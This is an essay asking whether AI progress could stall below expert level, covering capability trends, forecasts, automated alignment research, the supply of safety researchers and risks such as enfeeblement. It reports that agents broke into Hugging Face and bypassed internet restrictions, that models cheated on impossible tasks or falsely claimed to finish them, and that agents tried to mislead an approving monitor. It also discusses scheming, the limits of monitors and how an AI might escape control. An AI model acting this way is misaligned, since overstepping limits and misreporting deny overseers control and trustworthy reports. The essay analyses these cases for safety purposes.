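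The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark scores, shows no slowdown either. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rate since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon is doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

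So AI hasn't stalled on the tasks these measures cover. But most of those tasks have answers that someone can check quickly, and a plateau in research judgement could begin without showing up in either measure.

METR has started to test judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are no earlier results to compare these findings with, so they can't show whether AI is getting better at such work.

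### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies' records of their own agents reflect real research more closely. In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents could handle had stayed flat from January to July, based on the first such records OpenAI published. If that had continued, it would have been the best evidence yet of a stall.

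Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%, according to figures OpenAI published in November. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from researchers giving the agents different kinds of task.

Naam also used the new figures, but estimated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than expected from METR's trend.

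Both accounts could be right, judging by OpenAI's numbers. Suppose that success falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve each time a task doubles in length, and that the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The length at which agents succeed half the time then rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each month's curve is fitted to only two data points. Agents that improve in this way would take over longer and longer tasks while still failing one short task in five, and someone would still have to spot the failures.

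The evidence on ideas is similar. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers polled would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. Yet the researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

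On this evidence, AI can already replace more than just beginners at OpenAI, though people still come up with most of the ideas. A plateau in this range would do harm, but AI may not stay there. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would lead on ideas for much longer.

### What could slow AI down?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is based on the computing needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's computing, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes up half, the same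 increase makes the total five and a half times as large.

Companies have been able to pay for their investment in AI so far. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But investment can't keep rising at its present rate for long. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Five more years at that rate would bring their spending to $12.6 trillion a year, more than a third of what the American economy now produces annually. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study that already finds scaling hitting limits and AI "not yet paying its way".

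Shortages of electricity or memory chips could slow progress sooner, because power stations and chip factories take years to build even for a company with plenty of money. Those shortages would ease as construction finished. A shortage of human experts could also make a stall last longer, though it probably wouldn't start one.

All this makes a slowdown likely, but a slowdown may fall well short of a plateau. Suppose half of AI's progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and computing power stops growing. The Epoch index would rise by 7 points a year instead of 14. Over an eight-year training lag, it would gain 56 points, more than the 41 that separate GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra. Progress might fall by more than half, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods, and a rising index doesn't guarantee better research judgement. Still, a long stall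 probably requires methods to stop improving too.

One source of progress can also stop while another takes over. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the models became far more capable, mainly because OpenAI improved the later stages of training and taught them to reason at length. The first stage started improving again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly measurement error.

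If AI stalled, employers could keep replacing junior staff. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford research from the same year, which found that the use of AI agents was still below 10% in almost every business function. Firms could therefore spend years automating more work with the systems they already have.

### Can AI keep its own progress going?

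AI might also overcome these limits by speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much this was already happening. They reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

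METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

An earlier analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, suggested that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be temporary, and that progress would slow again as computing power returned to its trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz replies that this holds only for the models Anthropic has released, and that the unreleased models that came after Mythos have kept up the faster pace.

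Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because METR had to let Anthropic redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of it AI caused.

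Even a real doubling of research speed need not lead to endless acceleration, because the next improvement may be harder to find. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research. If each generation needs three times as much research as the one before, it will take one and a half times as long. If each needs only one and a half times as much, it will take three quarters of the time. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say which is closer to the truth.

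AI development still depends on people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them and made few contributions working alone. Those who used the company's most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply AI has made overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

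If both numbers were right, something other than staff time would be the main limit, perhaps waiting for experiments to finish. Progress would then be at most 1.8 times as fast even if the staff did all their work instantly. But staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and better AI could reduce the number of experiments they need. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Even if correct, that forecast covers only a small part of an eight-year training lag.

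### What do forecasters expect?

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. Their main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

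That is a large change to base on a report with most of its evidence missing, and the group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. They also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz is also worried about 2027 but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

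Other forecasts give much later dates, partly because they are about different things. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Typical date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
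| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI passes harder tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts surveyed in April and May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's date is late because its definition would not be met while AI lagged in even one occupation. AI could surpass experts in most sciences in the 2030s and still not meet the definition until 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

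Someone who forecasts 2050 may expect AI to improve steadily until then, so the date alone doesn't imply a plateau. Steady progress could still do the same damage as a plateau if it were as slow as it once was in chess.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a government-backed panel of experts, treats a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as plausible, along with steady progress and rapid acceleration. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also includes a stall among its scenarios for AI up to 2030. Neither document settles how likely a stall is, because a scenario only describes something that could happen. The scenarios also stop at 2030, when a stall that began in 2026 would have lasted only four years, half the training lag in the illustrative field.

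### Would anyone stop progress on purpose?

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but only briefly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. By 25 September it had announced a broader pause of its most capable models, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Less than eight weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

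In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI's improvement to buy "an extra year or two" for safety research to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Amodei has since published a second part setting out what he thinks AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

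A two-year pause is shorter than the eight years of training an expert needs, so it could matter only by lengthening a delay that was already long. For example, if AI would otherwise surpass the illustrative field's experts in year 7, before any shortage appeared, the pause would move that to year 9 and leave the field 50 short of its 3,000 experts.

Some people want a pause with no fixed end. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has called for one that lasts until alignment and security are much better. If governments enforced such a pause by treaty, it could last longer than the training lag. But students and employers would at least know from the treaty that AI was not about to take over the experts' work, which they could not know in a technical stall.

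### Multiplying the conditions

The plateau scenario requires four conditions to hold together. Its probability is the product of the four values below, each of which assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold. The values are illustrations for a research field that requires eight years of training, not estimates from data.

| Condition | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces many beginners | 40% | 80% |
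| They do not become experts by another route | 30% | 70% |
| AI stalls before it surpasses experts | 15% | 60% |
| The stall outlasts the training lag | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 0.2% | 17% |

The low value for a stall would suit readers who find the AI Futures forecast convincing or expect AI to pass quickly through a narrow range of human ability. The high value would suit readers who think research judgement needs feedback that developers can't easily get.

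The values for the length of the stall come from its yearly chance of ending. If that chance is 25%, the stall has a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of lasting eight years. If it is only 8%, the chance of lasting eight years is about 50%. For an occupation with four years of training, the chances of the stall lasting that long would be 32% and 72%.

The estimate depends most on how long a stall would last. Raising that condition alone from its low to its high value makes the scenario five times as likely. The same change makes it four times as likely for the chance of a stall, 2.3 times for the lack of another route to expertise, and twice for displacement. These factors follow from the ranges in the table, so someone with firmer views on AI progress would get a different ranking. The length of a stall is also the hardest condition to estimate, because nobody has yet seen AI stall at this level.

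The illustrative field would lose all its experts only if the stall lasted 18 years, rather than eight. With the same yearly chances of the stall ending, the probability that all four conditions hold falls to about 7% with the high values and 0.01% with the low ones.

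## Would there be enough people to do and check AI safety research?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. AI agents can now do much of the experimental work, and on some problems they do it better than people. People still decide which dangers to study, judge whether a proposed fix removes the danger or only improves a test score, and notice when reassuring evidence is misleading. In the plateau scenario, AI would stay unreliable at those tasks for years while fewer people learned to do them.

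### AI researchers at work on ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten common faults out of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program tested that model. The agents could see one another's code and scores, so they could build on whatever worked. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

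On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so a method that left one test unimproved got no credit for improving the others.

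The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not a drop in all ten. The study's check for such damage could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The revised version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

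Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, although the paper's chart shows 82% for the agents.

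Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model's score and passed the check on its general abilities. A researcher might have fixed that after one trial run. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 5 points, the best would look about 13 points better than it was. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of more than 60 points on deception, but the agents' chance to try again might explain much of it.

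In a further test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, which counts against the view that people must at least set the direction. But people had already made the more important choices by picking the ten faults and the tests, and they had read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before accepting it. The agents' own choices were conventional, since 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed an approach that other researchers had published in 2023. Chen and colleagues also note that this kind of automation could fail when nobody has measured a danger yet, because the agents then have no score to raise.

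In two earlier studies, success also meant improving a number. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

### When reassuring evidence is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing it is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a company that must estimate how likely its next model is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden aim. The company can't measure this directly, because it can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and watch what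 happens. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much each one proves.

It must also combine the results, and somebody has to notice if the studies share an assumption. Missing this can be a serious mistake even if every study is sound. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Ten studies test for scheming and find none, and each had a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss a scheming model only about six times in a million, so the model is almost certainly not scheming. But if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every study miss scheming, the chance that the model is scheming is still about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1).

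Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because developers train AI on human approval, which tends to leave the errors people overlook. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

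Checking matters more in AI safety research than in most fields because the AI that does the research may have reason to conceal problems. Most sciences eventually correct their errors, as physics did when later experiments and theory showed that light does not travel through an invisible medium called the aether. But a company that wrongly judges its AI to be safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. If that AI then helps to judge its successor, the company will be relying on an untrustworthy researcher.

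Today's models already misreport their work. According to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. In the study of ten faults, an AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In most of these runs, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved its code. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from these 39 runs.

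That record is encouraging, but the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and approved the code, and another Claude model ran and judged the final audits. If these models miss the same problems, the results would not show it. Using a rival company's model as the monitor would be an easy improvement, though it would help less if that model had been trained on much the same data.

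### Which safety research can people check?

Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because some safety research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He sorts research by how people can judge it. Some work aims to improve a clear number, as in the study of ten faults. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people who disagree about what an experiment shows can run another one. The rest is what Carlsmith calls conceptual, meaning that neither experiments nor mathematics can settle it, so people have to judge it by thinking about it. People have often failed to agree on such questions, as the history of philosophy suggests.

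Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could train an AI on problems from the two easiest levels of difficulty, then test it on a third, harder level that they can still mark. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on a fourth level that they can't mark. A scheming AI could defeat this plan by behaving well only on the problems people can mark, so researchers would have to detect or prevent scheming first.

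Carlsmith's target is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such an AI would have surpassed human safety researchers or come very close. If AI plateaued below that level, it would do most of the measuring and experimenting, but people would still have to do the conceptual work. The number of people needed would depend on how much conceptual work there is. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching his target won't require major advances that experiments can't test.

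A commenter in the forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that even experimental research can be hard to check. If an AI reports that a paper has overlooked something, a person can usually confirm it, but nobody can confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that research on making AI more capable has the same problem, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it. The reply is good but incomplete, because a company that overlooks a danger may not be able to undo the harm, whereas one that overlooks a better way to train its AI only loses some money.

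Carlsmith also points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give an AI feedback. A general shortage of experts probably wouldn't stall AI as a whole, but safety research is more vulnerable because it has so few to begin with. If too few people could tell good conceptual work from bad, developers would struggle to train an AI to do such work and would need those people for longer.

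In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) doubts that people could keep up with automated researchers. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, together they would write nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. Lermen calculates that growth in computing power alone could reduce this share to about a millionth by 2030.

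People don't need to read everything, though. The agents in the study of ten faults tried 1,601 methods, but only ten were winners, and a person could read ten short papers in a day or two. Reading a random sample can also reveal common problems. If 2.4% of runs involve cheating, a random sample of 100 runs has a 91% chance of including at least one that does. Samples of this size usually miss rare problems. If only one run in 10,000 involves sabotage, the chance of including one is 1%.

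To find rare sabotage, people would need an AI to screen the work they didn't check themselves. Lermen objects that alignment researchers are still trying to build an AI trustworthy enough to do this. He also warns that people stop double-checking once a system has been right for a while. At the rate of cheating in the study, a reader would see about 40 honest runs for every dishonest one. So a fairly small staff could oversee a great deal of automated research, but only if they stayed alert and could recognise subtle faults.

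### Many juniors, few mentors

People with that ability already seem to be scarce. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. They said there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even well-funded organisations can take on only as many juniors as their senior staff can teach, so most hire people who can work with little supervision from the start.

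These organisations rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust, because a bad hire would take up so much of senior staff's time. Fellowships give juniors a chance to earn such a recommendation. But some organisations said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

MATS calls these findings impressions, not statistics, and it has a financial interest in them because it raises money to train people. Besides the shortage of mentors, internal headcount rules kept some large organisations from hiring more people even though they had room for them.

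AI could make it harder for juniors to prove themselves. At the time of the interviews, technical teams mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing line of research, which is what the agents in the study of ten faults do for $4 an hour. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations also expected people who create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A junior who can't get a job running experiments loses both the practice and the chance to impress a mentor. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers notice when AI has designed code badly, while juniors often accept it.

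AI could also let each mentor teach more people. Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four hours, so she can supervise five. If AI answers the routine questions and cuts this to two and a half hours each, she can supervise eight. But if she has to spend more than seven and a half of her 20 hours checking the AI's research, she can no longer supervise five. Safety organisations could find out which effect is larger by recording how many juniors each senior researcher supervises before and after they adopt AI agents.

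### Four missing years in a fast-growing field

A pause in training new experts does more harm in a growing field because most of its future experts haven't joined it yet. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI safety experts would have grown by 25% a year. If nobody joins or leaves the field for four years, it will have 1 ÷ 1.25⁴, or about 41%, of the experts it would otherwise have had.

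The table compares this with the steady field described earlier, which has 3,000 experts and loses 100 a year to retirement. The percentages are shares of the number of experts each field would have had if training had continued as usual.

| | Fast-growing field | Long-established field |
|---|---|---|
| Experts now | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| After four years of normal training | 2,441 | 3,000 |
| After four years with half the usual arrivals | 1,721 (70%) | 2,800 (93%) |
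| After four years with no arrivals | 1,000 (41%) | 2,600 (87%) |

The shortage could also appear sooner in AI safety. If training takes three years, and people stopped training new experts today, the supply would start to fall in year 3 and the full effect would arrive by year 7. In the steady field, where training takes eight years, the supply would not start to fall until year 8. A stall in AI progress could therefore harm safety research even if it were too short to harm most sciences.

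Recovery would also be difficult. If the growing field returned to 25% annual growth, it would remain four years behind permanently. To catch up within five years, it would have to grow by about 50% a year, but many of the people who would have taught the newcomers would be missing.

This example is too pessimistic for several reasons. The growing field still has its original 1,000 experts, so there is a shortage only if the amount of work has grown. It probably would have if companies kept releasing more AI systems that needed checking. Experienced people can also move in from neighbouring fields. MATS found that the leading AI companies move their own engineers into many of the jobs that involve building safety measures into products. Four years without any new experts is also an extreme case, and MATS found plenty of people still trying to enter the field.

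### Should people still train for this work?

If AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters think likely, and overtakes safety researchers soon after, anyone who starts a three-year training in safety research now will finish after AI can already do the job. A few people might still direct teams of AI researchers, but those jobs would probably go to people with experience. A newcomer might do more good by pressing companies to use their AI for safety work before they build something more dangerous, or by going into government. MATS found that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that they can't learn much of it from reading.

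Training is most valuable, however, if the forecasters are wrong. In a plateau, the world would need human safety researchers for years, and anyone who had trained while others gave up would be in great demand. Even if AI reaches human level, people may still be useful for a while. In *When do alignment researchers retire*, a 2024 forum discussion, Seth Herd guessed that some people would keep doing technical alignment research for a few years between human-level AI and superintelligence. But he also thought there was about a 50% chance of catastrophe.

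This choice depends heavily on how long the training takes. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make human safety researchers unnecessary. Someone who trains for three years would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of still being needed at the end, compared with 17% for someone who trains for eight. A doctorate could therefore be a bad bet while a short fellowship followed by a job is still reasonable. But the shorter route may mainly teach people to run experiments, which AI already does well, and leave too little time to develop research judgement.

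Training as a safety researcher may also be good for society but bad for the trainee. If AI surpasses safety researchers in 2028, a few hundred people will have spent some years learning a job that no longer exists. If AI stalls and nobody has trained, too few people will be able to judge whether the AI systems companies release are safe. The second outcome seems much worse, so society has good reason to keep training some people even if most turn out not to be needed. But each trainee risks her own career, and she could reasonably want to be compensated for that.

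Trainees and funders could also agree in advance on what would change their minds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, so the examiners know the outcome but the AI doesn't. If an agent could repeatedly pick out safety findings that later turned out to be wrong, without any hint of what to look for, people would have much less reason to start training for the job. Higher scores on known faults would be only weak evidence of that ability.

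## Would a long plateau make AI more or less dangerous?

The most feared AI disasters involve systems that outwit the people in charge of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a deceptive AI would be very hard to counteract if it were smarter than people. If AI stalls below the level of the best experts, people keep an intellectual advantage over it.

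To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to do things nobody has done before, such as keeping itself running on other people's computers while skilled opponents try to shut it down. Some of its plans would fail, and it would have to work out why and try something else. AI in the plateau scenario is bad at learning from failure this way. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open research questions dropped their ideas too early or spent days defending a wrong conclusion. An AI with those habits could do damage, but it would probably lose a long contest against capable people.

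A stall would also give the defenders time. When AI improves every few months, researchers have barely understood one model before its developer replaces it. During a ten-year stall, they could study similar models, learn how they usually fail and build monitors to catch those failures. Courts could settle who pays when an AI causes harm, and insurers could work out the risk from real claims. Amodei asked for only an extra year or two, and even that would require rival companies to cooperate.

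*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is pessimistic about AI overall, but two of its reasons for pessimism would weaken in a plateau. One is that AI changes faster than regulators can respond. The other is that societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies", like the caution people slowly learned towards spam email and online propaganda.

### What is the time worth with fewer experts?

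The extra time is useful only if people know how to use it, and in the plateau scenario fewer people are learning how. The table gives a rough idea of the loss in the illustrative field described earlier, which has 3,000 experts. It adds up the years of work they do before AI surpasses them. "Half the usual entry" means the field takes only 50 beginners a year for as long as the stall lasts.

| When AI surpasses experts | Years of expert work with normal entry | With half the usual entry |
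|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Year 10 | 30,000 | 29,900 |
| Year 20 | 60,000 | 56,400 |

By this measure, the extra time from a plateau keeps nearly all its value. Even in a young field such as AI safety, with 25% annual growth and three years of training, halving recruitment would reduce the work done in ten years by only about a quarter. People would still get far more done than if AI surpassed them in year 2.

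But the table counts all expert work as equally good. By year 20, a quarter of the remaining experts would have trained since AI took over the beginners' tasks. If they are worse at spotting errors, the loss is larger than the table shows, and it is largest at the end of the stall, when good judgement may matter most. People might also waste the time, because a visible stall could make AI look less urgent, and legislators and funders might turn to other problems.

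### Relying on AI that isn't good enough

AI can do harm by being worse than the people it replaces. A forum essay written when Gemini 2.5 Pro was new illustrates this with a story about a company that dismisses 99% of its architects and sells buildings designed with a chatbot. A property developer has a block of flats designed this way. The basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, there is no boiler room, and the flats overheat in summer and grow mould. The developer still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because the design was cheap. The tenants have to live with the mistakes because a housing shortage leaves them with little choice.

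In the story, other industries follow. Employers prefer graduates who are good at prompting a chatbot, and a shrinking group of real experts tries to fix the AI's mistakes. With fewer experts to learn from, the AI gets worse. Planes crash and the power fails, but the AI companies and their political allies blame other people. In the end, an AI-built warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

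The essay describes this scenario as very unlikely. Much of the public already dislikes technology companies, so failures like these would probably lead to a backlash and strict regulation. The story avoids that backlash only by giving a few rich people control of the media and most politicians. The essay still presents the disaster as likelier than a takeover by superhuman AI, because it requires only an AI good enough to fool people. Even an AI with no harmful aims could cause it through incompetence. The danger would persist as AI improved if people's trust in it grew faster than its ability.

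Some of the evidence is out of date. The essay cites the poor results of early-2025 language models on olympiad problems, but AI has since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The scenario also depends on people ignoring obvious failures. A country that had dismissed its air traffic controllers would have good reason to rehire them after the first crash, while most were still young enough to work.

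The argument is more convincing where mistakes take a long time to discover, as in much of science or when a safety test misses a fault in a new AI system. The people who could have caught these mistakes may retire before anyone knows there is a problem.

### Losing the ability and the reason to take decisions back

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower process called enfeeblement. People hand decisions to AI because it is convenient. AI then makes business and public life faster and more complicated, until the only practical way to cope is to hand over more decisions. Eventually people have little reason to learn anything, and nobody knows how to run civilisation without AI. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared people in this condition to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".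 The paper argues that they would also become worse at working out what matters to them.

Complete enfeeblement doesn't fit a plateau well. In Hendrycks and colleagues' illustrative story, people stop learning because "much more capable AIs" take care of almost everything. In a plateau, experts would be scarce and probably well paid, so some people would still want to become experts.

A partial version is easier to imagine. Suppose a hospital has an AI that reads scans adequately, and it doesn't replace its last radiologists when they retire. If it later wants people to read scans again, it will have to train them for years while still paying for the AI, an expense its competitors won't have. The hospital could therefore lose both the ability to return to human radiologists and much of its incentive to try, even though the best radiologists would still do better than the AI.

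Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence over society by depending on AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems can work without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could be in the same position.

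The obvious remedies can also backfire. A government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. This would preserve their incomes but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

Only some of this requires AI that is better than people:

| Part of the argument | Must AI be better than people? |
|---|---|
| Firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over ("anticipatory disinvestment") | No, they only have to expect it |
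| Employers and audiences choose AI because it is cheaper | No |
| Governments replace police and soldiers, who might refuse orders | No, if the AI is obedient and good enough |
| Governments get most of their revenue from AI's work | No, but AI must do most of the work in the economy |
| The economy and the law become too complicated for people to follow | Not necessarily, because speed and volume may be enough |
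| Leaders leave major decisions to AI because it makes them better | Yes |

A plateau would therefore let much of this process begin but make it harder to complete, because institutions would still need human experts. Those experts might be the only people who still had much influence. A government that needed a few thousand specialists but could do without millions of clerks and soldiers would have less reason to care what the clerks and soldiers wanted.

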